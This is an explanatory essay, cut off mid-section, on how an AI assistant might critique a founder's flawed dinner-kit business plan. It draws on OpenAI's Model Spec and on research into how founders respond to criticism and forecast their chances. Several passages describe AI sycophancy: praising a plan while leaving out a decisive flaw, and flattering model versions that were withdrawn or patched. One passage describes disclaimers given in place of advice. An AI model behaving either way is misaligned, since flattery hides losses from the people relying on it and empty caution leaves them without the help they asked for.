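# How an AI assistant should critique a founder's flawed business plan

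## The request, the standard and a sample plan

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Many founders now use one, and some ask it whether their business plan is any good. Answering is harder when the plan has a serious flaw and the founder hopes for encouragement and may be days away from committing savings or quitting a job.

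The founder has asked for both an opinion and encouragement, and the two requests conflict. An opinion is useful only if it could have been negative, and a request for encouragement rules that out. The opinion matters more when the founder hasn't yet resigned. A founder who learns of the flaw before resigning can still change the price, try the idea at weekends or keep the job, but a month later the salary will have stopped.

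### How founders use AI for planning

*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) reviews 112 articles from 2023 to July 2026 on how generative AI affects entrepreneurs. It cites a survey of thousands of entrepreneurs by the payroll company Gusto, in which 47% of those who founded a business in 2024 used generative AI, more than double the share in 2023. That figure counts any use, including help with emails, so the share who asked for a judgement on a plan was presumably smaller. The survey is two years old, and overall use has probably grown since.

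Founders also use AI to test ideas. Two works in the review look at the effects. Santoro and colleagues studied nine startups and found that AI made experiments cheaper and shortened the time from an idea to a test of it. But D'Angelo and colleagues found that what entrepreneurs already believed about their idea shaped how they used the AI, and its answers then reinforced the belief. Lu and colleagues give the example of a founder who asks why a sleep app for college students will succeed. The question assumes the app will succeed, so the likely answer is a list of reasons why.

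Zhao, Pineda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Beyond the Screen* that entrepreneurs with few resources often lack professional feedback on their business documents, while they use ChatGPT and similar tools for loan applications and business plans. The researchers ran three workshops in Maryland, with 14 people in all, on BizChat, an AI tool that writes business plans. Their version of BizChat showed each section of the plan beside what the entrepreneur had told it, so that people could catch a wrong price or a product that the AI had made up. This check is useful, but it only tests whether the document matches the founder's account, so a plan can pass it and still lose money on every sale. When one participant later showed a printed copy to two people, one said it was official and the other wanted to bulk it up, but neither remark was about whether the business would work.

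### Four terms

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to say what pleases the user rather than what is accurate or useful. If a founder plans to sell handmade lamps for $50 that cost $60 to make, it would be sycophantic to praise the accessible pricing and not mention the loss. The assistant can be courteous without being sycophantic. It can call the lamps beautiful, if they are, and add that each sale loses $10.

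A *base rate* is the share of comparable cases that had a given outcome. If 100 cafés opened in a city in one year and 45 closed within five years (invented numbers), the base rate of closure is 45%. Those 100 cafés are the *reference class*, and a different reference class could give a different base rate.

*Overconfidence* means rating one's chances, ability or knowledge higher than the evidence supports. A new café owner who puts the risk of closing at 5%, but can name nothing that sets this café apart from the other hundred, is overconfident. An owner with a signed contract to cater for three offices may have good reason to put the risk below 45%. Optimism alone doesn't prove overconfidence, and neither does failure, because well-judged ventures sometimes close too.

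*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A lender who estimates a 70% chance of repayment on each of many loans is well calibrated if borrowers repay about 70% of them. A single loan can't show whether the lender is well calibrated. Similarly, if an assistant tells a hundred founders that their plans will almost certainly fail, and forty of the businesses do well, its warnings were badly calibrated, even if each one sounded prudent.

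### Why praise, harshness and a list of risks all fail

Praise makes the founder more confident in the plan without improving it. AI tools tend to answer in a confident tone, with tables and references, and Lu and colleagues argue that founders may mistake this for rigour. They cite a problem-solving experiment by Krupp and colleagues in which participants accepted more than half of the AI's incorrect answers as correct. A founder who wants to hear that the plan is good is unlikely to check the AI's praise more carefully than those participants checked its answers.

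A harsh reply at least contains the bad news, but "this will fail" gives the founder nothing to check. It doesn't identify the wrong number or the change that would fix it, so the founder can only believe it or not, and someone who has already drafted a resignation letter has a strong motive not to. A harsh reply can also be wrong. Some plans have one bad assumption that a higher price would fix, and condemning the whole plan may talk the founder out of a worthwhile business.

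A neutral list of risks is the easiest reply to defend afterwards, because it is accurate and complete. But a list of fifteen risks might put the loss on every lamp ninth, between trademark registration and the chance of a bad review. The loss is a *decisive flaw*, which means it sinks the plan, however good the rest is, unless the founder repairs it. The other fourteen are ordinary troubles of running a shop. Giving all fifteen equal weight leaves the founder to rank them, which is the part the founder needed help with. The length of the list makes this worse. In an experiment, Kanis and colleagues found that using AI to evaluate startups increased information overload.

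### What the developers' rules ask

OpenAI sets out its standard in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the change on the grounds that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

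*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the current rule on flattery, the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the model should approach questions objectively by default. Users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on a guess about what would please them. In the same summary, honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

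OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules and left style to the user's preferences, so a founder who asks for a gentle answer can have one. Another change, under the value of human agency, is that the model must not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, according to a comparison of the August and October editions in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026).

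The October 2025 edition of the Spec, which is no longer in force, was more concrete about feedback. OpenAI (2025) wrote that an assistant critiquing someone's work should act as a firm sounding board and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user shared a haiku that broke the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. A warm reply that never mentioned the syllables counted as a violation, even though every sentence in it could pass as sincere. The 2025 edition also ruled out white lies and treated deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying. By that standard, an assistant lies to a founder if it notices a decisive flaw in the plan and deliberately leaves it out of the critique.

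The same edition called for more explicit statements of uncertainty when the stakes are high, but advised against percentages unless the user, in this case the founder, asked for them. That advice is in tension with calibration, because nobody can measure calibration from phrases such as "I think" or "it might be".

In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A business plan consists largely of premises about prices, costs and customers, so this clarification matters here at least as much as any rule about tone.

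Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is a constitution for Claude. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Applying rules means finding the one that covers a founder who asks for support, whereas applying an account of good character means working out what an honest and caring adviser would do for that founder. The second approach leaves more to the model's judgement, which helps in cases that nobody foresaw but makes the answer harder to predict.

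Written rules are a poor guide to what a model will do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and it had to withdraw a fawning version of GPT-4o in April 2025. On the day of the October 2026 revision, it also changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce overly flattering language. According to Releasebot, the change applied to people on the Free and Go plans and those who weren't signed in, but not to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans.

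### Where serving the user and being honest pull apart

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives a principled reason for making models defer to users, based on human autonomy and intellectual freedom. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. On this view, a founder is an adult who may spend savings on a plan that is unlikely to succeed, and an assistant should not stand in the way.

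Honesty conflicts with a request to "please be supportive" only if the founder is really asking not to know. The founder could want a kind tone, which creates no conflict because an assistant can point out a fatal number kindly. The founder could also want the best case for the plan, perhaps to rehearse for an investor meeting. The Spec allows this if the user asks for it explicitly, and the assistant can make the case while making clear that it is one side. Or the request could mean "don't tell me about any problems". An assistant eager to please will act on that last reading, but the current rule excludes such guesses about what someone wants to hear. The 2025 edition similarly let a user set aside the rule against lying by explicit instruction, but never by implication.

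In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the revised Spec describes two opposite failures. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they did not fully anticipate, where they most need its abilities. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own and risks paternalism. OpenAI gives the example of a user about to send an angry email. The model may mention that the user could regret it and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz paraphrases this more bluntly, saying that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them be idiots.

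The assistant should therefore treat the founder's plan and the decision to resign separately. It should say whether the plan's numbers add up, because that question has a definite answer. Whether to resign also depends on things only the founder can weigh, such as how much the present job hurts and how bad it would be to lose the money. OpenAI took a similar line in 2025 on a user who asked whether to end a relationship. It treated a flat "yes" as a violation because that answered the question for the user. An assistant also broke the rules if, when asked whether to buy a certain stock, it only explained that it was not a licensed adviser and listed what investing involves.

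The rules don't specify how hard to press. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. One example in the new Spec does resemble the founder's case. A user who once asked the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets now wants a lava cake. The model would violate the Spec by placing the order without comment or by firmly refusing. It should ask whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait a little, as 日本時事新聞 describes. One light question seems about right for an inexpensive dessert, but a founder with a resignation letter and a plan that cannot cover its costs probably needs a clear statement of the flaw and the reasoning behind it before the choice goes back to them.

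### The sample plan

In this invented example, a founder wants to sell dinner kits (boxes of measured ingredients with a recipe) to people who live alone. The founder plans to deliver the kits weekly in a single city.

| Item | Figure in the plan |
| --- | --- |
| Price | $36 a week, or $156 a month |
| Food, packing and delivery | $30 a week, or $130 a month |
| Contribution margin | $26 a month per customer |
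| Fixed costs | $9,000 a month |
| Churn | 5% a month (the founder's assumption) |
| Acquisition cost | $40 per customer (the founder's assumption) |
| Founder's savings | $120,000 |
| Founder's living costs | $4,000 a month |

In the monthly figures, a month is one-twelfth of 52 weeks. *Contribution margin* is what a customer pays in a period minus the costs that customer causes in it, here $156 minus $130. *Fixed costs*, such as kitchen rent, stay the same however many customers there are. *Churn* is the share of customers who leave each month. At 5% churn, a business that starts the month with 200 customers loses ten. *Acquisition cost* is the average amount spent to win one new customer, for instance on advertisements and introductory discounts.

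The founder pastes all of this into a chat with an AI assistant, asks what it thinks, and adds, "I resign on Friday, please be supportive."

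## What happens when founders hear frank criticism

If founders ignored bad news, an assistant would do little good by telling the dinner-kit founder about a flaw before Friday. Economists have often modelled entrepreneurs as too overconfident to learn anything from outsiders about their own chances. The opposite worry is that founders overreact to criticism and give up businesses that would have worked. So we need to know whether criticism makes founders quit, which founders quit, and how the others get on.

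Some researchers have studied founders who received a verdict on their own venture. Others have studied founders who took a course, many of whom then closed their businesses without being told to. Some of the most encouraging results come from the courses, but they are evidence about training, which is a much larger intervention than an assistant's criticism of a plan.

### Founders who learned their rank

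In a new venture competition, founders present their businesses to a panel of judges. Some competitions privately tell the losers how they ranked, and others tell them only that they lost. *Learning from Feedback* (Howell, 2021) used this difference to measure the effect of negative feedback, and found that it raised the rate at which founders abandoned their ventures by 13%.

An earlier version of the study, Howell (2017), describes the data, which cover 4,328 ventures in 87 competitions across 17 US states. In 34 competitions, the company that ran the judging software emailed each venture its overall rank and its rank on criteria such as team and technology. Losers in the other 53 saw no ranks. None of the 34 advertised the ranks in advance, so founders who wanted feedback couldn't have chosen a competition for it.

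Howell measured how much the gap in continuation between low-ranked and high-ranked founders widened when founders knew their rank. The gap alone would not show the effect of knowing, because low-ranked ventures are weaker and close more often anyway. Among losers who never saw their rank, those in the lower half were 6.2 percentage points less likely to continue than those in the upper half. Among losers who saw it, the gap was 8.6 points wider, at 14.8. A venture counted as continuing if it had at least one employee besides the founder in August 2016. About 66% of ventures did not continue, and 8.6 is 13% of 66, which gives the headline figure.

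Howell's estimates suggest that much of this gap arose because stronger ventures became more likely to continue, not because nine more of every hundred weak ventures closed. Low-ranked losers who saw their rank were only about 2 points less likely to continue than those who didn't, while high-ranked losers who saw theirs were 6.6 points more likely to continue. The split is rough because the competitions that sent out ranks also had more ventures that were already incorporated. Still, Howell concludes that feedback encouraged near-winners to persist at least as much as it pushed the poorest performers to leave. For founders who didn't know they had lost narrowly, honest feedback was good news that an assistant can't give if it praises every plan.

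Founders acted quickly. The effect was 7.9 points within six months and rose only to 8.9 after two years. This timing suggests that the founders were reacting to the email, since a slow loss of customers or investors would have taken longer to show. Howell also found no effect of negative feedback on later outside funding, so a lack of outside funding doesn't explain why the low-ranked ventures closed.

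The founders seem to have been right to listen. The judges' ranks predicted later success even in the competitions that kept them secret, where the ranks could not have influenced anyone. Across all the competitions, moving up by a tenth of the field raised a venture's chance of outside finance by 1.8 percentage points. In another draft, Howell reports that none of the low-ranked ventures that weren't told their rank went on to great success, and infers that the feedback probably did little harm to society by discouraging future stars. This is only partly reassuring, because just 3% of all the ventures went public or found a buyer, so one would expect very few stars in the lower half anyway. Whom founders usually ask for advice may also matter, because the scores of investors, lawyers and corporate executives had similar predictive power, but those of judges who were entrepreneurs themselves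 had none.

Founders gave more weight to better evidence. They responded less when fewer judges had scored them and when the judges disagreed. Founders responded more if they had not yet incorporated, had no outside investors, or were building software rather than hardware. Howell suggests that these founders had invested less that they couldn't recover, so they gave up less by stopping. Women, who led 21% of the ventures, responded more than twice as strongly as men. Howell attributes this to greater overconfidence among men, though the same gap would appear if women were reacting too strongly.

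This is the best evidence that criticism, as distinct from training, changes what founders do, but it applies only partly to a chat with an AI assistant. On average, 17 judges had scored each venture, and founders trusted small panels less, so they might well discount the opinion of one assistant. Founders also learn from a rank how their venture compares with others, but not what is wrong with it. The sample leaves out local businesses such as restaurants. A dinner-kit service in a single city, with thin margins and a kitchen to rent, probably has more in common with a restaurant than with most of the startups in the data.

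### Comments on particular faults

Yu and Robb (2016), in *Does Feedback Sentiment Affect Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied judges' written comments in a state-sponsored competition for technology firms. The competition awarded prizes of up to $250,000, and 1,459 firms took part between 2012 and 2015. In the first round, firms typically received comments from about three judges, in tones that ranged from sarcastic to very encouraging. Software graded each sentence on a scale from very negative to very positive.

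Weak plans attract more negative comments, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the comments with the effect of the weakness. Yu and Robb addressed this by using differences between judges. Some judges write more negatively than others about almost every firm, and an algorithm decided which judges each firm got. For each firm, the researchers measured its judges' usual tone from their comments on all the other firms, then used this to estimate how drawing a negative judge affected the firm. The method works if the algorithm did not send harsh judges to weak firms. The algorithm matched judges to firms by industry where possible, but Yu and Robb saw no sign that judges in certain fields were consistently harsher.

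Among about 170 firms that reached the semifinals and submitted a revised plan, those that had received more negative comments were more likely to improve their score in the next round. They were probably also more likely to improve their rank, although that result was weaker. Yu and Robb conclude that negative comments helped only if they addressed specific areas, such as the market or the business model. Their tables offer little support for "only", because restricting the analysis to firms with specific comments removed just one of the 173 firms, which left almost no firms with vague comments for comparison. A comment also counted as specific if it contained keywords for one of six broad areas, so "needs a team" would qualify.

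Yu and Robb's other main result concerns survival after the competition, and it covers nearly all the firms, whether or not the comments they received were specific. On average, the tone of the comments made no difference to whether a firm closed. But negative comments made firms in the top quarter by first-round score less likely to close, and those in the bottom quarter more likely to. The middle half showed no effect. The strong firms apparently used the criticism to improve and the weak ones to stop, which is what one would hope for.

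The result needs confirming. The paper is a December 2016 draft labelled preliminary, one of its sections is still empty, and no final version seems to have followed. Yu and Robb also had to infer many of the closures. They counted a firm as closed if it had posted nothing on social media since December 2015, but some small firms stop posting without closing.

A comment could be polite and still count as negative in this study. When a judge questioned a projected gross margin of 95% by writing, "I'm unaware of any business with that gross margin", the program rated the comment as very negative. An assistant could object to the 5% churn in the dinner-kit plan in a similar way. So the study gives no reason to think that rudeness helps.

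What a founder changes after criticism may matter as much as whether they change anything. In *From critique to catalyst*, Motley, Katila and Leatherbee followed 316 teams led by academics who were trying to turn research into businesses. The teams often changed the core of their idea after negative feedback, and those that did were more likely to bring something to market. Changes at the edges showed no such link. In the dinner-kit business, the price and delivery method would belong to the core, and the recipe cards to the edges. But teams weren't randomly assigned to change their core, so the link may exist because abler teams are both more willing to rethink an idea and better at selling it.

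Yu and Robb also describe a randomised trial by Wagner, who compared written feedback on business plans with no feedback in an incubator, a programme that houses and supports young firms. Four years later, the ventures that had received feedback were more likely to appear in certain business databases, which suggests that more of them had survived. However, all the ventures had already won funding, so the feedback was probably mostly advice on improving. The trial therefore shows little about what happens when founders are told frankly that their plan doesn't work.

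### Inventors told to stop

The closest parallel to the founder's request is the Inventor's Assistance Program, which the University of Waterloo in Canada launched in 1976. Inventors pay for an opinion on their idea. Analysts rate the invention on 37 factors and send the inventor a report, which often recommends stopping. Cummer (1998), then chief executive of the centre that ran the program, described it in *Commercializing Inventions*. By then it had assessed almost 12,000 inventions. Inventors paid C$345 for a report that cost the centre about C$750 to produce, and a government grant covered the difference.

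When the analysts advise an inventor against going on, they explain which factors are causing the trouble. They also suggest dealing with those factors first if the inventor still wants to proceed. An assistant could do much the same for the dinner-kit founder.

In 1996, researchers telephoned 1,095 former clients to find out what they had done. The table leaves out two whose ratings were missing.

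| Rating | Advice | Clients | Followed the advice | Ever sold the invention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Develop it | 24 | 91% | 25% |
| B | Go on if further data support it | 45 | 83% | 11% |
| C | Go on, but expect modest returns | 204 | 79% | 16% |
| D | Doubtful, further development not recommended | 657 | 49% | 4% |
| E | Stop (strongly recommended) | 163 | 59% | 2% |

Three-quarters of the clients received a D or an E, and about 400 of those 820 people carried on. Cummer writes that, given their lack of success, they clearly should have stopped. The table doesn't quite show this, because the 4% and 2% who made sales are shares of everyone with each rating, including the half who took the advice and so had nothing to sell. A fairer figure divides the 30 clients who made any sales by the 400 or so who persisted. If all 30 were in that group, about 7% of it made sales. That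 is still less than half the 16% among clients with an A, B or C, so the analysts could evidently tell better inventions from worse ones. But 7% is less hopeless than 2%, and an honest adviser should quote the figure for people who persist. Even inventions that reached the market usually didn't make money, since their median return was negative, according to Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*.

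Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, asked why so many inventors carried on after being advised to stop. Of those inventors, 29% kept spending money on the project and 51% kept spending time. Optimists spent 166% more money than pessimists. Past spending also mattered, and an inventor who had already put in $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. The researchers measured overconfidence, defined as too much faith in one's own judgement, separately from optimism and found that it had no effect on the decision to continue.

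The researchers attributed the effect of past spending to the sunk-cost bias, which means letting money that is already gone influence whether to spend more. That is plausible, but the effect could also arise because some inventions cost more to develop at every stage. An inventor with an expensive one would have spent more before the report and would need to spend more after it. Time had a similar effect. Adomdza's earlier thesis on clients of the same service, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, found that the longer people had worked on an invention, the more likely they were to discount the advice.

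Whichever explanation is right, the advice came late. Åstebro and Koehler (2007) report in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* that the average inventor had already spent C$6,625 out of pocket by the time of the assessment. Howell's results fit this pattern, since founders who had not yet incorporated or taken outside money were the most willing to change course. If the assistant holds back the bad news for three months to be kind, the dinner-kit founder will probably find it harder to listen.

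These surveys have no control group, so it's unknown how many of the half who stopped would have given up without the advice. The inventors had also paid for an expert's verdict, which suggests they were readier to hear one than a founder who asks for support.

Even so, advice that half its recipients ignore can be worth giving. In the survey, about 38% of all clients were advised to stop and did. At C$750 a report, the programme would cover its costs if each of those people saved about C$2,000 they would otherwise have wasted. This rough calculation ignores any good inventions they abandoned. Astebro and Gerchak (2001) estimated the value more carefully in *Profitable Advice* and found that, under plausible conditions, the information was worth more to the inventor than both the fee and the full cost to society.

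Cummer reports that the centre was debating whether to be much firmer. Clients followed a strong recommendation to stop more often (59%) than milder advice (49%). The wording may explain the difference, but the inventions with the lowest rating were also worse, so their owners may have had doubts of their own. The argument against firmness was that many people learn by going through the process and might miss useful lessons if they stopped. This makes sense when the founder can learn without risking much. The dinner-kit founder could learn most of the same things by selling twenty boxes at weekends, without first giving up a salary.

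### Courses, classmates and accelerators

Founders who take a good course also close their businesses more often. In *Learning to Quit?*, Bailey, Fehder and colleagues (2026) offered training to a random subset of 553 science and technology startups in 12 shared workspaces across the United States. The startups offered training were more likely to shut down, and did so sooner. The survivors among them raised more money than survivors in the control group, raised it faster, and had higher revenue and more employees.

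The course gave an overview of an MBA programme in entrepreneurship in six weekly four-hour sessions. Every startup got $1,000 for taking part in the study, whether or not it received training. In an earlier draft, Bailey and colleagues (2024) reported that peak employment was 21–28% higher in the trained group. These averages include people who were offered the course but never attended, so the effect on those who did attend was probably somewhat larger.

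The researchers think founders closed more often because the training helped some of them see that their prospects were poor, which the researchers call "rational quitting". The sessions may instead have confused or discouraged founders, or taken time they needed for their business. The survivors' success supports the researchers' explanation, but it doesn't show whether the course improved any business. When the weakest startups close, the average of the rest rises even if none of them has improved.

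When the researchers counted all the startups in each group, including the closed ones, the trained group was still more likely to raise venture capital. Closures alone can't increase the number of startups that find investors, so the course must have helped some of them. But the study is a poor guide to criticism, because the benefit could have come entirely from learning how investors think or how to price a product, without any teacher telling a founder that the business was weak.

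Founders in the trained group who closed their startup were less likely to go straight into another one. They also seemed less likely to switch to a new product or market when their startup was struggling, although that result was statistically weak. Some may have learned that running a startup didn't suit them, while others may have become discouraged. An assistant that wants to avoid discouraging founders has good reason to mention any repair that would make the plan work.

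Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, examined whether training makes founders too critical. They followed 382 entrepreneurs from two randomised trials in Milan and Turin. Everyone attended eight three-hour sessions on testing ideas and developing a startup, but only one group learned to work like a scientist, by starting with a theory of why the business should succeed, drawing predictions from it and testing them.

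For the dinner-kit founder, this would mean writing down why people who live alone should keep ordering, and deciding beforehand what result would prove the theory wrong. If only 5% of customers leave each month, about 95 of 100 trial customers should still be ordering after a month. If only 75 are, the founder can see that the theory is probably wrong without an adviser saying so.

At first, the scientifically trained founders dropped their projects more often than founders in the control group. They also lowered their estimates of a project's worth before dropping it, and did so earlier than the control group. This could have been good judgement, or it could have been a habit of finding fault with everything, which would have led them to drop good projects along with bad ones.

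Coali and colleagues reasoned that if the training had made founders too critical, the projects they dropped would be better than those the control group dropped. They compared the two sets on whether they had attracted outside funding and how experts had scored them. The projects dropped by trained founders were not significantly better on either measure.

This test is sensible, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference because only some of the 382 founders quit. Funding is also a doubtful measure here, because a project that its founder drops after a few months has had little time to attract money, however good it was. The expert scores are less open to this objection.

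The later results are more convincing. When the researchers contacted the founders again in 2022 and 2023, about five years after the training, the earlier difference in termination rates had reversed, and the control group had given up more of its projects. Many of those founders had apparently reached the same decision later, after spending more. The trained founders had turned a larger share of their projects into launched ventures, and the ventures they had kept were more likely to be still running. They had also come up with more new ideas, unlike the American founders, who tended not to start again straight away. If the training had led founders to discard many good projects, the control group should have ended up with more working businesses, but it didn't.

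Both groups in Italy received advice and teaching, so the benefit came from the method of testing beliefs, which only one group learned. An assistant can suggest such a test in a few sentences, but one paragraph at the end of a chat is unlikely to have the same effect as the 24 hours of instruction those founders received.

Founders also hear criticism informally. Yu and Robb summarise Lerner and Malmendier's study of a business school that placed MBA students in sections at random. Sections with more former entrepreneurs started fewer businesses. Experienced classmates probably talked the others out of their weaker ideas, though this is an inference from how many businesses people started. That explanation is slightly at odds with Howell's finding that the scores entrepreneurs gave as judges did not predict success, although a classmate has months to question a plan, while a judge has only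 a few minutes.

Accelerators are short, intensive programmes that teach founders and help them raise money. Bailey and colleagues, citing Cohen and others, write that accelerators now state helping weak ventures "fail fast" as one of their goals. Yu found that founders in accelerators received more frequent feedback than those outside, and closed their companies sooner if their idea was poor. Because accelerators offer so much at once, it is hard to say how much the feedback contributed to the earlier closures.

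### Advice from an AI

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that is the closest study to the case of a founder consulting a chatbot. The researchers gave randomly selected small-business owners access to an AI business assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They detected no effect on revenue or profit across all the owners.

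The assistant's effect varied with how well a business was doing at the start. Owners of businesses that were doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while owners of those doing well may have gained over 15%. The evidence for a gap between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for the gain, so Otis and colleagues say only that owners of the stronger businesses "may have" benefited.

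The difference between the weaker owners and the others seems to have come from which advice they chose to follow. The researchers found no sign that the weaker owners asked worse questions or got worse answers.

The dinner-kit plan shows how this can happen. Suppose an assistant's suggestions for increasing profit include a 10% discount to attract customers and a 10% price rise. Each $36 box leaves only $6 after food, packing and delivery. The discount would cut that to $2.40, so the founder would need two and a half times as many customers to earn the same total. The price rise would lift it to $9.60, so the founder could lose more than a third of the customers without earning less. Both suggestions sound reasonable, so two founders with the same list could end up in very different positions, and the one who needs more help may be less able to tell which suggestion is dangerous.

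If that is what went wrong in Kenya, an assistant should do more of the choosing, by saying which change matters most and warning against any that would make things worse. Otis and colleagues did not test this, because they compared owners who had the assistant with owners who didn't, not different styles of advice. Their trial also wasn't about criticism. The owners already had businesses and wanted help running them, whereas the dinner-kit founder has only a plan.

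GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the models founders use now are far more capable. They are more likely to detect that a discount would eliminate most of the margin, and they can work through the founder's figures before recommending anything. This could well reduce the harm to weaker owners, so the 10% loss is a poor estimate for today's assistants. But better advice only helps founders who act on it, and one who hopes for encouragement may still choose the most pleasant suggestion.

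A founder in a chat can also ask again, which the losers in Howell's competitions could not do. If the first answer is discouraging, the founder can reword the question, leave out the awkward number or open a new conversation. The assistant can't prevent this, and it lacks the authority of 17 judges. But it can give a reason that doesn't depend on its authority, such as the $6 margin on each box, which doesn't change when the founder rewords the question.

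## How founders judge their chances and what they stand to lose

The dinner-kit founder may accept that each box leaves only $6 and still expect to succeed because friends love the recipes. Research on owners' predictions suggests that the assistant should treat this confidence as very weak evidence about the plan. But confidence doesn't prove that a plan is bad, and some people have sensible reasons for starting a business at poor odds.

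*Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) has the best-known figures on how founders judge their chances. In 1985, the researchers surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, about two-thirds by starting a firm and most of the rest by buying one. Each owner rated the odds, out of 10, that their own business would succeed, and then the odds for "any business like yours". On average, they gave their own business 8.1 and similar ones 5.9. A third of the owners rated their own success as certain, and 125 of them gave similar businesses less than an even chance.

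Poorly prepared owners rated their chances about as high as well-prepared ones. The researchers looked at nine features that earlier studies had linked to success, such as having owned a business before, experience with the same products and more starting capital. Together, these features explained about 1% of the variation in the owners' ratings.

The survey didn't define success or set a date for it. The typical owner had already been in business for a year, so firms that closed within weeks were missing, and the survivors had some reason to rate themselves above average. That could explain part of the gap between 8.1 and 5.9, but it hardly explains why a third of the owners were certain they would succeed.

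Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate an option's merits once they have chosen it. That would be another reason to raise the flaw before Friday, but the survey can't confirm this effect because everyone surveyed had already committed.

### Three ways to be overconfident

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three mistakes that researchers had often lumped together. *Overestimation* is rating one's own performance or chances too high, like a student who got three quiz answers right but thinks she got five. *Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high against other people. *Overprecision* is being too sure of an estimate, whether the estimate is high or low. For example, when people give a range they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile, the range contains it less than half the time.

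The dinner-kit founder has overestimated the business if far more than 5% of customers leave each month. Believing that these recipes will beat the competition is overplacement if the competitors' recipes are just as good. Refusing to consider any monthly churn outside 4% to 6% before having any customers is overprecision. A trial would test the churn figure, and a tasting would show how the recipes compare with those of rival kits. To address overprecision, the assistant can ask for a wider range and check whether the plan works at both ends.

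Overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. Suppose everyone expects to get five out of ten on a quiz, but it is hard and everyone gets two. People have a rough idea of how they did, so they might guess three for themselves. They know less about how others did, so they stay closer to the original five and guess four. They have overestimated their own score but ranked themselves below everyone else. On an easy quiz, people tend to underestimate their own score but rank themselves above everyone else.

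Running a new business is hard, so by this theory owners should overrate their own chances but rank themselves below their rivals. Yet 68% of the owners in Cooper's survey gave themselves better odds than they gave similar businesses. Perhaps people who ranked themselves low never opened a business, or owners judge themselves on the part that feels easy, such as cooking, rather than on keeping customers.

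### Comparing forecasts with results

Cooper and colleagues didn't know how the businesses turned out, so they couldn't check the odds founders gave. *Forecasting Errors of New Venture Survival* (Hyytinen, Lahtonen and Pajarinen, 2014) compares expectations with outcomes for people starting businesses in the United States and for start-ups in Finland. Founders in both countries were too optimistic on average, and their expectations barely distinguished the businesses that survived from those that closed. They were less overoptimistic about a typical venture than about their own, though about a quarter gave no estimate for a typical one. An assistant could therefore ask the founder what usually happens to meal-kit businesses before asking about their own.

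Business owners can be too optimistic about their sales even when they could earn money for an accurate forecast. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) compared 18,060 sales forecasts from 6,594 American firms with a payments company's records. Owners predicted their sales through that company for the next three months and could win a reward, $25 in the early rounds, for coming within 10%. Only 18% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 16% on the optimistic side, roughly equivalent to predicting $118 for every $100 of actual sales.

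Owners differed widely, though. Among firms that made at least eight forecasts, the most optimistic tenth overshot by 51% or more on average, and the most pessimistic tenth undershot by 37% or more. An assistant that took a fixed percentage off every founder's forecast would make the pessimists' forecasts worse.

The owners were also too sure of their forecasts. They gave a lowest and a highest figure for their sales, and actual sales fell outside that range 39% of the time. They had sales records and were looking only three months ahead, whereas the dinner-kit founder has no sales yet and needs a forecast for most of a year.

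Bloom and colleagues tried several ways to improve the forecasts. Rewards of $400 cut average optimism by about three-quarters, which suggests that some owners knew their first forecast was too optimistic. But because some owners guessed too high and others too low, accuracy hardly improved. Showing owners their recent sales helped a little. Practice exercises and thinking through good and bad scenarios first made no measurable difference. None of the gains lasted until the next survey. An assistant probably won't achieve much by telling the founder to imagine the worst case. It would do better to work out the worst case itself or suggest a trial that produces real sales figures.

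*Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation* (2026), an American study, compares 17 million business applications with what followed. Applicants overestimated how many people they would employ in their first year, mainly because many expected to become employers and never did. Those who expected to hire and did so typically hired more people than they had predicted. So an assistant shouldn't assume that every founder's growth figures are inflated. The result doesn't show that the growing firms were profitable, since a business can hire people while losing money.

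### Can confident people be reasoning correctly?

Camerer and Lovallo's 1999 market-entry experiment is the usual evidence that overconfidence draws people into business. Players decided whether to enter a market in which only the top few entrants could profit. One version ranked entrants at random, and the other ranked them by their scores on a skill or trivia test. Players saw sample questions before deciding and took the test afterward. More players entered when the ranking depended on skill, and Camerer and Lovallo concluded that players overrated their own skill.

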